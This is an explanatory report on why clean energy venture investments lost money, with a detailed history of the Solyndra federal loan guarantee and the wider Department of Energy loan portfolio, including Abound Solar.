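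The shortage theory predicts a higher premium in clean energy than elsewhere. The premium was much lower in non-digital energy in both periods. In digital energy, it was at first about the same as in information technology, then dropped by almost three quarters. The researchers conclude that venture capitalists were not "leaving money on the table".

The test can detect a shortage of Series A money, but a shortage of money for later rounds would lower the premium instead of raising it. In the two-round example above, a startup with a good process raises Series A but fails because it has no money for its plant. If this happened often in energy, companies with Series A money would do hardly better than companies without it, which is what happened after 2010. The low premium is therefore compatible with the financing risk that Nanda and colleagues describe. Van den Heuvel and Popp acknowledge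 that they cannot rule out financial constraints.

### Scott Brown's election

To test the effect of demand directly, the researchers looked for an event that suddenly changed how much demand investors expected. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. This would have made fossil fuels more expensive and clean energy more attractive. The Democrats had just enough Senate seats to overcome a filibuster until Senator Ted Kennedy died in August 2009. In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, unexpectedly won Kennedy's seat, leaving the bill almost no chance of becoming law.

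If investors cared about future demand, they should have backed fewer clean energy startups after the election and chosen them more carefully. Clean energy's share of startups raising their first Series A round fell from 4.9 percent in the nine months before the election to 3.7 percent in the nine months after. But the study includes only 34 clean energy startups across both periods. If the total number of deals was about the same in each, the drop is from roughly 19 companies to 15.

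The second part of the test compares how the companies did later. Van den Heuvel and Popp used information technology startups as a control group, since a climate bill should not affect them, and calculated

(energy before − energy after) − (information technology before − information technology after).

This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove changes that affected all startups, such as the recovery from the recession. A negative result means that energy startups funded before the election did worse than expected. The researchers made the comparison for six months and for nine months on each side of the election:

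| Outcome | Six months | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised a Series B or C round | −42 points* | −25 points |
| Had an exit | −5 points | +16 points |
| Went public | −8 points | −9 points |
| Returned at least five times the Series A money | −9 points | −11 points* |

(* Significant at the 5 percent level.)

The largest estimate is for follow-on funding. *Determinants of Venture Capital Investment in Clean Energy*, Zhang's (2022) summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls this result significant, but it is significant only in the six-month comparison. The estimates for exits are indistinguishable from zero, and the nine-month estimate has the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts.

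The results on returns rest on very few companies. Eleven of the clean energy startups had an exit, and the researchers knew the value of only three. Much of the measured effect also comes from the control group. In the six-month comparison, the estimated effect on returns is −0.50 on a logarithmic scale. Of this, 0.33 arises because information technology startups from before the election did better than later ones, and 0.17 because clean energy startups did worse. The estimate is valid if clean energy startups would otherwise have shown the same difference as information technology startups, but the sample is too small to check this.

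Other events of the same months could have had similar effects. The Copenhagen climate summit failed in December 2009, a few weeks before Brown's victory. That was also bad news for demand, so it fits the general theory, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of Brown's victory. Federal stimulus money was reaching energy companies during 2010 and may have helped the later group. Natural gas and solar panels were getting cheaper, which affected energy startups but not software startups, so the control group could not correct for it.

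The timing of the bust only partly fits the demand explanation. According to van den Heuvel and Popp, the rapid growth in clean energy investment ended in 2008, while hopes for a national climate policy were still rising. Investment then dipped slightly, stayed high until 2011 and fell steadily after that. Brown's victory could have contributed to the later fall. But according to Gaddy and colleagues, investors cut Series A funding sharply from 2010 onward because they were realizing how much trouble their earlier cleantech companies were in.

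Broader evidence does suggest that investors respond to climate policy. *Essays on the Role of Policy and Venture Financing in Clean Technology* (van den Heuvel, 2022) uses indices built from American newspaper articles. Venture investment in cleantech tended to be higher when newspapers covered environmental policy more, and lower when policy was more uncertain. These are correlations, but they cover a much longer period than the 18 months around one election.

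### Where the two explanations agree

The two sides partly agree. Van den Heuvel and Popp also attribute the losses partly to the rarity of very large successes, which they explain much as Nanda and colleagues do. A dominant software company is hard to displace because its customers cannot easily switch, and a drug company has patents, but a company selling electricity has to accept the market price.

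Nanda and colleagues say that weak demand is one reason for the missing acquirers. If the government charged for carbon emissions, utilities would have a motive to buy companies that could cut them. The real disagreement is about capital cost, where van den Heuvel and Popp have the better evidence. Investors funded biotechnology despite its high capital costs, while digital energy companies did poorly even though they needed little capital. Capital cost probably did the most damage to companies that also lacked pricing power and a likely acquirer.

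Weak demand does not explain every case either. World demand for solar panels kept growing during the bust, partly because of European subsidies. The American solar startups had a large market, but other manufacturers could serve it more cheaply. A carbon price would have helped solar power compete with coal and gas, but it would not have made expensive panels more competitive with cheap ones.

### The credit crisis, shale gas and Chinese panels

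Many investors blamed the losses on bad luck. The financial crisis of 2008 made it harder to borrow for factories, and Third Way's *Nothing Ventured* documents a steep fall in United States venture investment across all sectors. Hydraulic fracturing opened up large shale gas reserves, which lowered the price that wind and solar power had to match. Chinese manufacturers built far more solar panel capacity than the market needed, and panel prices plunged.

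Gaddy and colleagues accept that the financial crisis, cheap gas and cheap Chinese solar panels all did harm, but argue that most companies failed for other reasons. The pattern of losses supports their argument. Software and medical startups went through the same financial crisis with better results. Cheap panels should have helped developers of solar farms, but investors in deployment companies got back only about a quarter of their money. The electric car company Better Place failed even though it was not competing with gas-fired power stations or Chinese panels. Opower and Nest were the sector's great successes, even though they sold ways of saving energy, which cheap gas makes less valuable.

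Cleantech companies were also exposed to these shocks partly because of the kind of business they were in. Energy prices often move sharply, and a company that needs ten years and several large funding rounds will probably go through at least one recession or price collapse before it makes a profit. A software company that can exit in four years is more likely to avoid both. An investor in 2007 could have expected that some shock of this kind might happen, even though the shale boom itself was not predictable.

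### What public grants and investments achieved

Governments have also funded energy startups, and the results help to show where money was scarce. The best evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which the Department of Energy (DOE) gives small companies about $150,000 for early tests (Phase 1) and then about $1 million for later demonstrations (Phase 2). The economist Sabrina Howell obtained DOE's rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013. The data, described in Howell's 2019 report for DOE, cover the offices for renewable energy and efficiency and for fossil energy. Howell compared companies ranked just above the cutoff for a grant with those just below it. These companies should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

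*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that the early grants nearly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also highlight an increase of at least 30 percent in patents, weighted by how often other patents cite them. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reported higher revenue, and stronger effects among companies that were short of cash. The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes, and probably not by giving companies a mark of approval.

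Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the larger Phase 2 grants had almost no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Nearly 40 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Howell found signs of adverse selection, meaning that the companies that did apply tended to be the weaker ones.

Van den Heuvel and Popp found a similar pattern among clean energy and electric vehicle startups. Those that received public money within two years of founding were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A round, and those with early private seed money were 11 points more likely. But among startups that raised a Series A round, those with early public money were no more likely to exit. This comparison is less reliable than Howell's, because officials may have picked companies that would have done well anyway.

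Public investments averaged $15.4 million after Series A, compared with $0.7 million before it. Companies that received them after Series A were about 19 points more likely to exit than companies that raised nothing further, though this difference is only weakly significant. The comparison also favors public investment, since a company that can raise money is usually healthier than one that cannot. The publicly funded companies were about 3 points less likely to exit than companies that raised more venture capital. The margin of error runs from roughly 21 points less likely to 15 points more likely, so the claim that public investors did no worse than private ones is weakly supported. Van den Heuvel and Popp also cite Goldstein and colleagues, who found that early awards from ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, did not significantly raise a startup's chance of an exit.

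Howell's results show that some promising companies lacked money at the prototype stage, which the VC premium test could not detect because it began with Series A. A small grant could get these companies to venture investors but could not supply a factory, an acquirer or customers. Van den Heuvel and Popp therefore recommend starting with demand-side policies, meaning taxes, rules or purchases that increase demand for the product. They argue that governments should invest in startups only after that, and should choose useful ones that are unlikely to produce the very large returns venture funds need. In the abstract of their 2023 journal version, they repeat this advice but are more cautious about public funding, writing that it "might" help to attract venture capital, where the 2022 abstract had "can".

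### Patient capital since 2015

If slow development was the problem, investors who can wait longer should do better. Gaddy and colleagues hoped that pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and rich families would be such investors. In June 2015 the White House announced that institutional investors and foundations had pledged $4 billion for clean energy companies and technologies. At the Paris climate conference that December, Bill Gates and other wealthy investors promised money for early-stage companies. A year later they launched Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a fund of more than $1 billion planned to last twenty years, twice as long as usual.

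An investment that returns ten times the money earns 58 percent a year over five years, but only 12 percent a year over twenty. To earn 20 percent a year for twenty years, it would have to return 38 times the money. Long-lived funds therefore need either larger successes than ordinary venture funds or backers who will accept lower returns for the sake of the climate.

Breakthrough's first fund is planned to run until about 2036, so any verdict on it is early. One of its first investments, the battery developer QuantumScape, went public in 2020 before it had a product to sell. Its shares rose sharply within weeks, then lost more than 90 percent of their peak value over the next two years. Investors who sold early could have made a lot of money, but the company had not yet shown that it could manufacture batteries at a profit.

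Results in the wider market are also mixed. Early-stage cleantech investments from 2015 to 2019 showed large paper gains at the end of 2025, but investors had not yet recovered their money in cash. Ordinary venture funds seem to have avoided the hardest problems. Dalla Fontana and Nanda (2022) found in *Innovating to Net Zero* that venture-backed companies had shifted their patenting away from technology based on new science.

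The largest returns of the second boom came from electric vehicles, where a company can build a brand and charge more for it. In a 2022 column, van den Heuvel and Popp cited Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, which was worth 125 times its Series A funding when it went public in 2020. They thought such successes might make the second boom turn out better than the first, but Nikola went bankrupt in February 2025.

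Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker founded in 2016, is the largest failure of the period. It raised about $15 billion in shares, loans and public support, far more than any company of the first boom. Volkswagen and BMW were shareholders and customers, so Northvolt had large orders and established companies with a reason to help, which the earlier startups had lacked. But its factory in northern Sweden produced a small fraction of the batteries it was designed to make. BMW canceled a €2 billion order in June 2024 after long delays, and disappointing sales of electric cars in Europe made it harder to raise more money. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Its failure is hard to blame on impatient investors or a lack of early orders. Chinese and Korean companies were already making good batteries cheaply, and Northvolt had to learn to do the same while paying for a huge factory.

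## Solyndra, from loan application to bankruptcy

Solyndra built an expensive factory before it knew how to make its product cheaply, and it sold that product in a market where buyers chose by price. Other solar startups did the same, but Solyndra is far better documented. The federal government had lent it half a billion dollars, so auditors, FBI agents and a congressional committee investigated it. Some of the people who wrote about it also took sides in the political argument that followed.

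### Glass tubes instead of flat panels

Chris Gronet founded the company in 2005. Its panels were rows of glass tubes. Solyndra coated an inner tube, 15 millimeters across, with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium that turns light into electricity. It then sealed this inside a 22-millimeter outer tube with a metal cap at each end, according to Solar Industry's *A Cautionary Solar Story?*

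A tube can catch light from any direction, including light reflected by the roof, so Solyndra's panels could lie flat and close together. Wind passed between the tubes, so the panels didn't need the strong supports that hold ordinary tilted panels down in high winds. This made them easier to install. The company designed them only for the flat roofs of commercial buildings.

Solyndra also made the doubtful claim that its panels would get more electricity out of a roof. They converted about 11 to 12 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with 14.3 percent for silicon panels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011). Silicon panels could therefore produce as much electricity while covering less of the roof.

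The tubes' great attraction in 2005 was that they contained no silicon. Most manufacturers make panels from polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, and subsidies for solar power in Germany and Spain had caused a shortage of it. The price rose from as little as $25 a kilogram to about $460 in early 2008. A panel needs roughly 6.5 grams of polysilicon for each watt of capacity, so at the peak the material alone cost

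6.5 grams × $0.46 per gram = $2.99 per watt.

At $50 a kilogram it would cost 33 cents.

These are spot prices, for immediate delivery. Panels sold for a little over $3.50 a watt in 2008, so most manufacturers were probably paying less for silicon under long-term contracts. Even so, a company that needed no silicon seemed to have a large advantage. But the high price also led suppliers to build new plants, and by mid-2009 polysilicon had fallen to between $50 and $70 a kilogram, where it stayed.

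### Cost and selling price

Solyndra always sold its panels for less than they cost to make. The table shows costs and prices in dollars per watt. All but two of the figures come from the Congressional Research Service and Solar Industry. The lower cost for late 2009 comes from Viswanath, of Pace University, and the price of silicon panels at that time comes from the Columbia Journalism Review.

| Date | Solyndra's production cost | Solyndra's selling price | Market price of panels |
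| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | No figure | No figure | More than $3.50 |
| Late 2009 | $4, or more than $6 | $3.24 | Less than $2 (silicon only) |
| 2010 | More than $4 | $3.24 | About $1.75 |
| August 2011 | $2 at best, in the new factory at full output | Target of $2.00 to $2.35 | $1.15 to $1.20 |

The $4 comes from Solyndra's filings with the stock market regulator and the $6 from an outside analysis of them. R. Todd Neilson, a former FBI agent whom Solyndra's board hired to manage the bankruptcy, calculated that from 2009 to 2011 each watt cost the company $3.92 more to make than it brought in, according to the Center for Public Integrity. At a price of about $3, that means a cost of about $7. The estimates probably differ in how much of the factories' overhead they include.

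In its first application to DOE, Solyndra claimed that its design could bring production costs below $1 a watt. But the film it used is hard to work with, and coating a tube is harder than coating a flat sheet. A former production executive said the company often had to throw panels away. The American company First Solar, which also avoided polysilicon, was making panels for less than a quarter of what Solyndra spent.

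A more expensive solar panel can still be the better buy if it is cheaper to install. A few days before the loan closed, a Solyndra official told DOE that customers saved about $1 a watt on installation. DOE's internal watchdog later found that the official's supervisor had acknowledged only half that much inside the company, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015). At the end of 2009, Solyndra panels sold for $3.24 a watt, while silicon panels were available for at least $1.24 less. The claimed saving would not have covered the difference, and the saving acknowledged internally would have covered less than half of it.

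Solyndra could not easily find customers elsewhere, because its tubes did not suit houses or large solar farms. It also depended heavily on European subsidies. Six European developers accounted for 71 percent of the sales agreements it had announced by December 2009. Spain had cut and capped its subsidy in 2008, and Germany was lowering its own each year.

### The application

Solyndra applied for a loan guarantee in December 2006, in a first round that drew 143 applicants. DOE narrowed these to 16, and Solyndra submitted its full application in May 2008. It wanted to borrow $535 million for a second factory, Fab 2. The factory's estimated cost rose from $713 million to $733 million, of which the loan would cover nearly three quarters.

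*The Solyndra Failure* (2012), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gives the most detailed account of DOE's review. The staff went through more than 300,000 pages and interviewed officials. Their chronology is useful, but the committee's Democrats and DOE disputed much of what they concluded from it.

The loan office had only four federal employees in early 2008, and that autumn it still had no outside consultants or approved method for estimating the credit subsidy cost. In December Kelly Colyar, the office's head of credit policy, pointed out that DOE had modeled only the finances of the borrower, a subsidiary that would own the new factory. If the parent company got into trouble, the subsidiary might stop receiving revenue and be unable to repay, so Colyar recommended modeling the two together.

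On January 9, 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, a committee of loan office staff judged approval of the application "premature" and sent it back. The committee noted the lack of an independent market study. It also wanted to know whether the product might become obsolete and how firmly the parent company would support the factory. A few days later the committee's chairman wrote that its members had unanimously decided not to continue discussions with Solyndra "at this time".

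Republicans described the decision to send Solyndra's application back in January 2009 as a rejection that the Obama administration then overturned. Jonathan Silver, who became head of the loan office that November, disagreed in sworn testimony in September 2011. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Solyndra and the DOE Loan Guarantee Program* (2013), the printed record of that hearing, Silver said career staff had already planned under President Bush to make an offer in March 2009. He added that the same committee that sent the application back in January approved it two months later.

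The two accounts are compatible. The committee had not permanently rejected Solyndra, and David Frantz, then the loan office's director, told investigators that he had submitted the application partly to "test out the process". But the committee had found serious gaps, and DOE then had only about two months to fill them.

### From conditional commitment to closing

Senators had asked Steven Chu, the new Energy Secretary, why the program had not issued any guarantees in four years. Chu told the loan office to work much faster. The stimulus law of February 2009 added a deadline and funded the credit subsidy cost. Steve Isakowitz, DOE's chief financial officer under both presidents, told the House investigators that applicants then had less reason to reduce their projects' risks, since a riskier project no longer cost them more.

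On March 10, 2009, a budget office employee wrote that the Solyndra deal was "NOT ready for prime time". The law required DOE to consult the Treasury, which learned only on March 17 that an announcement was imminent. The Treasury finished its review in about a day so that DOE could issue a press release on March 20.

Treasury staff wanted shareholders to supply 35 percent of the factory's cost instead of 27 percent, which would have cut the loan by about $59 million. They also preferred a partial loan guarantee and raised questions about DOE's rights to Solyndra's patents and other intellectual property after a default. One of them wrote that "the train really has left the station on this deal". Treasury officials later told auditors that they had enough time for the review and that DOE had addressed their comments. The Treasury Office of Inspector General nevertheless judged the review rushed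 and found no record of how DOE had dealt with the concerns.

Chu made the conditional commitment that month, before DOE had received the completed marketing and legal reviews, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Before the loan could close in September 2009, the budget office had to approve the credit subsidy cost. It took nine days, compared with an average of 28 for other guarantees. The White House and DOE had already scheduled a ceremony with Chu in person and Vice President Joe Biden by satellite. A senior budget official complained to Biden's office that approvals should determine announcement dates, not the other way round.

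Jeffrey Zients, the budget office's deputy director, replied at the September 2011 hearing that its staff had examined DOE's estimate thoroughly. In *The Solyndra Failure* (2013), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of a November 2011 hearing, Democrats also cited Isakowitz, a Bush appointee. He had told committee staff that DOE made the award on its merits and that Chu had asked nobody to cut corners. His statement is good evidence against deliberate favoritism, but it doesn't rule out that honest staff hurried too much.

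Republicans also pointed to a DOE financial model from August 2009 in which cash ran out in September 2011, the month Solyndra went bankrupt. The match is partly luck, because the model could not have accounted for the emergency money that investors later put in. But DOE's staff had noticed before the loan closed that Solyndra might run short of cash.

### Money from shareholders, and the events of 2010

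By the end of 2009, Solyndra had raised about $970 million from shareholders, nearly twice the amount of the guarantee. Silver argued at the hearing that some of the country's most sophisticated investors had studied the company and reached the same view as DOE. This is weaker evidence for the loan than it seems, because a company with a small chance of huge success can be a good investment for a venture fund and still be a bad borrower.

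In December 2009 Solyndra filed to raise up to $300 million by selling shares on the stock market. Argonaut was the largest shareholder, with 35.74 percent, according to Semiconductor Today (2010). It invested for a family foundation funded by the Oklahoma billionaire George Kaiser. Three months after the filing, Solyndra's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, warned of "substantial doubt" that the company could stay in business. Greentech Media noted at the time that auditors often add such a warning when a company keeps losing money. By then Solyndra had lost $558 million since its founding.

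President Obama visited the factory in May 2010 and praised the company as a source of economic growth. Soon afterwards Solyndra gave up the share sale and raised another $175 million from its existing investors. Greentech Media reported that the terms were probably harsh for earlier shareholders. Brian Harrison replaced Gronet as chief executive in July and began selling directly to retail chains, landlords and utilities. Solyndra had relied on installers, who mostly cared about price. Revenue rose from $100 million in 2009 to $140 million in 2010, but the company sold every panel at a loss. In November it laid off about 175 people, most of them temporary workers, and closed one factory.

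By December 2010 Solyndra had run out of cash. It had drawn $475 million of the loan by the end of that month, according to a news story that the blog Capitalists Rebellion (2011) reprinted. The House majority's staff faulted DOE for continuing to pay out money as the company's finances worsened. Republicans also complained that DOE had waived conditions Solyndra was supposed to meet before drawing more.

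DOE released the loan in installments, so in theory it could have stopped between them, as a venture fund can between rounds. But each installment made the next one harder to refuse, because the loan was funding the construction of a factory, and stopping halfway would have left DOE with a claim on an unfinished one.

### The restructuring of February 2011

Solyndra's two main investors, Argonaut and Madrone Capital Partners, agreed to lend another $75 million if DOE subordinated its claim, meaning the investors would be repaid first. If Solyndra went into liquidation before 2013, they would receive the first $75 million. DOE also gave Solyndra more time to repay and received additional collateral in return.

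The investors had good reason to insist on being repaid first, because otherwise the government would have received most of what their money bought if Solyndra failed anyway. Suppose liquidators raised $100 million and there were no other creditors. The government would have received all of it before the deal but only $25 million afterwards. The change in repayment order could therefore cost taxpayers at most $75 million, about a seventh of what they eventually lost.

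The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed a guarantee only if the loan "is not subordinated to other financing". The House majority concluded that DOE had violated the plain language of the law by making the deal, and that it had agreed to the terms before determining whether the law allowed them.

In a memo of February 15, 2011, DOE's lawyers argued that the ban applied when DOE issued a guarantee and did not prevent it from later giving up its repayment priority to limit a loss. Mary Anne Sullivan, a former DOE general counsel who reviewed the memo at the Democrats' request, called its conclusion "legally supported".

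The Treasury disagreed. Mary Miller, an assistant secretary, wrote to the budget office in August 2011 that Treasury lawyers read both the law and DOE's rules as forbidding subordination. She added that the Treasury had urged DOE in February to get approval from the Department of Justice and that, as far as she knew, DOE had never done so. *Continuing Developments Regarding the Solyndra Loan Guarantee* (2013), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, quotes her email at length. Democrats objected that the Republicans had called Treasury witnesses to the hearing but none from DOE.

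The wording of the law favors the Republicans. A lender's place in the order of repayment matters only when the borrower is in trouble, so a ban that lapsed at that point would protect very little. DOE's position makes more sense as lending practice, because private lenders often accept a lower place to keep a borrower in business.

### Whether the rescue was worth trying

DOE defended the restructuring as the best way to get taxpayers' money back. It estimated in late 2010 that immediate liquidation would return less than 20 cents on the dollar. Assuming Solyndra had drawn $475 million, DOE would have lost more than $380 million.

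The budget office's staff were much more optimistic about liquidation. In January 2011 they estimated that it would cost the government $141 million, according to *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012), a Physics Today summary of a Washington Post story. One staff member warned that Solyndra might well fail even after a restructuring, and that "additional funds would have been put at risk". The office first classified the deal as a modification of the loan, which would have required it to record any extra cost in the budget immediately. After DOE objected, the office treated the deal as a workout, an ordinary attempt to collect a debt. Zients testified that DOE's analysis had been reasonable given what officials knew at the time.

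After the restructuring Solyndra drew another $52 million, for a total of $527 million. (The Treasury's auditors give $528 million.) By August 2012 the government expected to recover $24 million and lose the other $503 million.

These figures show how likely success had to be for the rescue to make sense. Let p be the chance that a rescued Solyndra would repay the whole loan, and suppose that the government would otherwise lose the $503 million. Ignoring interest, the expected loss from the rescue is

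(1 − p) × $503 million.

If liquidation would have lost $380 million, the rescue was the better choice when p was above 1 − 380/503, or about 24 percent. If liquidation would have lost only $141 million, p had to be above 72 percent.

The budget office's figure of $141 million is hard to accept as the whole loss, because liquidators would have had to raise about $334 million from a factory designed to make one company's unusual tubes. It may have measured something narrower, and DOE's estimate of the liquidation value looks closer to the truth. But even a 24 percent chance of full repayment was optimistic, because Solyndra hoped to make panels for $2 a watt if everything in the new factory went well, and other companies were already selling theirs for about $1.75.

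### The last six months

Sales after the restructuring fell well short of the forecasts, but in July 2011 Harrison visited members of Congress and told them that revenue would double that year. Two of them, the Democrats Henry Waxman and Diana DeGette, later said they could not reconcile this with a bankruptcy filing less than two months after the visit, and urged the committee to question him. By August 20 Solyndra had $5 million in cash. Its sales over the previous seven weeks were $5.3 million, against a forecast of about $19 million.

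In June DOE had also made a conditional commitment to guarantee a loan for Project Amp, a plan to put solar panels on commercial rooftops. Solyndra was to be the only supplier for the first phase. The House majority's staff criticized DOE for approving the project when it knew how weak Solyndra was, and found that the project became a bargaining chip in talks about a second rescue that August. The rescue would again have lowered the government's priority for repayment, and DOE decided against it.

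Solyndra closed on August 31, 2011, and filed for bankruptcy on September 6. FBI agents and DOE investigators raided its offices two days later. DOE's Inspector General reported that 1,100 workers were laid off, while the House majority's staff reported about 1,800. The lower figure is more likely to be right. At the September hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Cliff Stearns, spoke of more than a thousand workers, and Silver said the company had almost a thousand at the time of the restructuring. The higher figure may include temporary workers or people who had left earlier.

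Neilson examined the books and found that Solyndra had spent the loan as agreed and recorded the construction costs correctly. His findings did not support the suspicion that somebody had stolen the money. The company had simply spent far more than it earned, and its losses totaled almost $1.1 billion by July 2011.

### The Inspector General's report of 2015

DOE's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, investigated Solyndra with the FBI for four years. The resulting report, *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015), concluded that company officials gave DOE misleading information both when they applied for the loan and while they were drawing it. The Inspector General described their conduct as "at best, reckless and irresponsible" and at worst an organized attempt to deceive. The Inspector General also found that DOE's checks had been weak, but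 put most of the blame on the company.

The investigation began in 2010 with a contradiction in how Solyndra had described its sales contracts. It had claimed firm contracts with set prices when it applied for the loan, but in the filing for its share sale it described "framework agreements", which committed customers to buy only once they placed an order. POWER's *OIG* gives the details.

In late 2008 Solyndra told DOE that it had four contracts worth more than $1.4 billion over five years. At least one of the customers had already warned that it would buy no more panels without a large discount. Solyndra made price concessions to three of the four without telling DOE or the engineering firm advising the department, according to Lincoln Daily News (2015).

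SBS's *Investigation finds Solyndra leaders repeatedly misled federal officials* reported that the claimed value of Solyndra's sales contracts grew to $2.2 billion in 2009. The company's internal forecast of what its contract customers would buy was more than $700 million lower, according to Fortune (2015). Before the loan closed, all seven customers had bought panels below the contract price or received offers to do so. Solyndra privately regarded the contracts as broken and was shifting to one-off sales at market prices. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone at Solyndra had explicitly told DOE this before closing, according to Government Executive's *Energy Report*.

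DOE had some of the evidence in its files. In June 2009 Solyndra sent DOE a contract amendment that canceled a customer's obligation to buy more panels. DOE's consultant did not point out what this meant, and later wrote that the customer still had to buy more than $300 million of panels. Solyndra also sent a spreadsheet from which a careful reader might have seen that it was not enforcing its contracts. The loan officers who received it told investigators they had not looked at it closely.

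DOE had the clearest warning whether or not Solyndra was honest. About a week before closing, a loan office employee emailed two senior officials about another DOE report, which forecast that rooftop solar systems would cost $2.50 a watt in 2015. The projection for Solyndra's product was $3.19, 28 percent more. The Inspector General thought this should have raised serious questions about whether the company could repay its debt. Such a long-range forecast could easily have been wrong, but DOE closed the loan a few days later without resolving the question.

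Gronet rejected the findings. His lawyer, Miles Ehrlich, said that nobody at Solyndra had made false or misleading statements and that three federal prosecutors' offices had examined the same allegations and declined to pursue them. Ehrlich blamed the collapse on subsidized Chinese panels. Gronet had earlier declined to speak to the House investigators, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Harrison and the company's finance chief, W.G. Stover, invoked the same right when they appeared before the committee.

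The Department of Justice told the Inspector General in early 2015 that it would not bring charges. Its spokesman explained that prosecutors consider both whether someone committed a federal crime and whether they have enough evidence to convict. The decision therefore does not show that Solyndra was truthful. But no court has tested the Inspector General's findings, and the FBI did not sign them.

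They also seem to conflict with Neilson, who concluded in 2012 that DOE had enough information to understand the risks. Part of the explanation is that Neilson mainly studied the company's accounts and what it had reported to DOE about its finances, while the Inspector General concentrated on the sales contracts. DOE could have known from the accounts that Solyndra was losing money on every panel and still have wrongly believed that customers had promised to buy $2.2 billion worth.

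### How much DOE could have foreseen

Silver told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that polysilicon prices had fallen after DOE's decision, which surprised Solyndra and many analysts. He also blamed the Chinese government, which had provided its largest solar manufacturers with more than $30 billion in credit in 2010. Solar cell prices fell 42 percent in the first eight months of 2011. Two other American manufacturers, Evergreen Solar and SpectraWatt, filed for bankruptcy shortly before Solyndra did.

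His argument is right about panel prices but not about silicon prices. The spot price of polysilicon had already done most of its falling by the middle of 2009, before DOE closed the loan, so DOE could have seen by then that Solyndra's main cost advantage had shrunk. It could not have known that panels would sell for $1.15 a watt two years later. But Solyndra was already losing money in 2010, when panels still sold for about $1.75 a watt, so a slower fall in prices would probably have delayed its failure without preventing it.

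### The allegation of political favoritism

Kaiser had raised money for Obama's 2008 campaign, and Republicans suspected that the loan was a reward. The House majority's staff found that Kaiser had been closely involved in Solyndra's decisions and lobbying, and that people in the White House knew of his stake. Democrats accused the majority of releasing three emails about Kaiser while holding back documents and interview statements that contradicted its interpretation of the emails. Government Executive noted that the committee's investigation did not substantiate the claim that the loan was a reward.

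The evidence that officials hurried is much stronger. Loan office employees told the Inspector General that they had felt "tremendous pressure" to process applications in general, and that it came from DOE's leaders, the administration, Congress and the applicants. Congress had spent years complaining that the program was too slow before some of its members criticized the Solyndra review in 2011 as too fast.

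## The other federal loans: Abound Solar, Beacon Power, Fisker and Tesla

Solyndra's guarantee was one of 34 loans and guarantees in DOE's portfolio in November 2014. They totaled about $28 billion and supported 30 projects, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015). Most were Section 1705 guarantees. DOE had also guaranteed two loans for the Vogtle nuclear plant under Section 1703 and lent directly to five carmakers through the Advanced Technology Vehicles Manufacturing program. Congress created the vehicle program in 2007 to help carmakers build more fuel-efficient cars. Congress let DOE lend up to $25 billion through the program and later provided $7.5 billion for the credit subsidy cost.

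| What the loans paid for | Number of loans | Amount committed | Amount paid out | Defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power plants | 14 | $10.2 billion | $9.6 billion | 0 |
| Wind farms | 4 | $1.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 0 |
| Geothermal plants | 3 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 |
| Solar panel factories | 3 | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | 2 |
| A biomass plant, a power line and an energy storage plant | 3 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 1 |
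| A nuclear plant | 2 | $6.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 0 |
| Car manufacturing | 5 | $8.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 2 |
| Total | 34 | $27.9 billion | $21.7 billion | 5 |

The table leaves out four guarantees that ended before DOE paid out any money. The five companies that defaulted were Solyndra, Abound Solar, the energy storage company Beacon Power, the electric carmaker Fisker, and Vehicle Production Group, a small maker of vans for wheelchair users. DOE had committed $1.53 billion to them and paid out less than 60 percent of it.

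The portfolio has grown a lot since then. The Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* lists $49.0 billion paid out by September 30, 2025, with $17.3 billion received in principal and $6.2 billion in interest. It gives actual and expected losses of $1.03 billion, or 2.1 percent of the money paid out. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives loss rates of 3 percent for the guarantee program and 1 percent for the vehicle program.

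The overall loss rate has fallen because the Department of Energy has lent more, and many of the newer loans have not had time to fail. Its total losses have barely changed since September 2020, when it reported losses of $1.02 billion on $29.6 billion paid out, a rate of 3.4 percent.

The $6.2 billion of interest is not profit, because DOE has to pay interest on most of the money it lends. In 2014 DOE said it expected $5 billion in interest over the life of its loans, and GAO found that several press accounts had reported this as a $5 billion profit. *Energy Dominance Financing 101*, a recent guide from the energy advocacy group ClearPath, makes a similar mistake when it compares interest of 6.6 percent with losses of 1.1 percent and concludes that taxpayers gained. Both percentages also appear to be shares of the $94 billion in loans DOE has issued, which makes them too low as shares of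 the money that has "gone out the door".

### Abound Solar

Abound made thin-film solar panels in Longmont, Colorado. In December 2010 DOE guaranteed a loan of up to $400 million to help it expand there and open a second factory in Indiana. Abound had received about $70 million by the time DOE stopped paying in September 2011. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2012.

*The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Abound Solar Manufacturing, LLC* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2014) attributes Abound's failure to faulty panels and falling prices. DOE had signs of both problems before it closed the loan. In October 2010 it learned that the panels were producing 6 percent less power than expected. In November it received a market study that forecast overcapacity of 45 to 50 percent in global solar manufacturing for the next three to five years. Loan officials said they had allowed for both problems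 in their financial model, but the auditors found no record of how.

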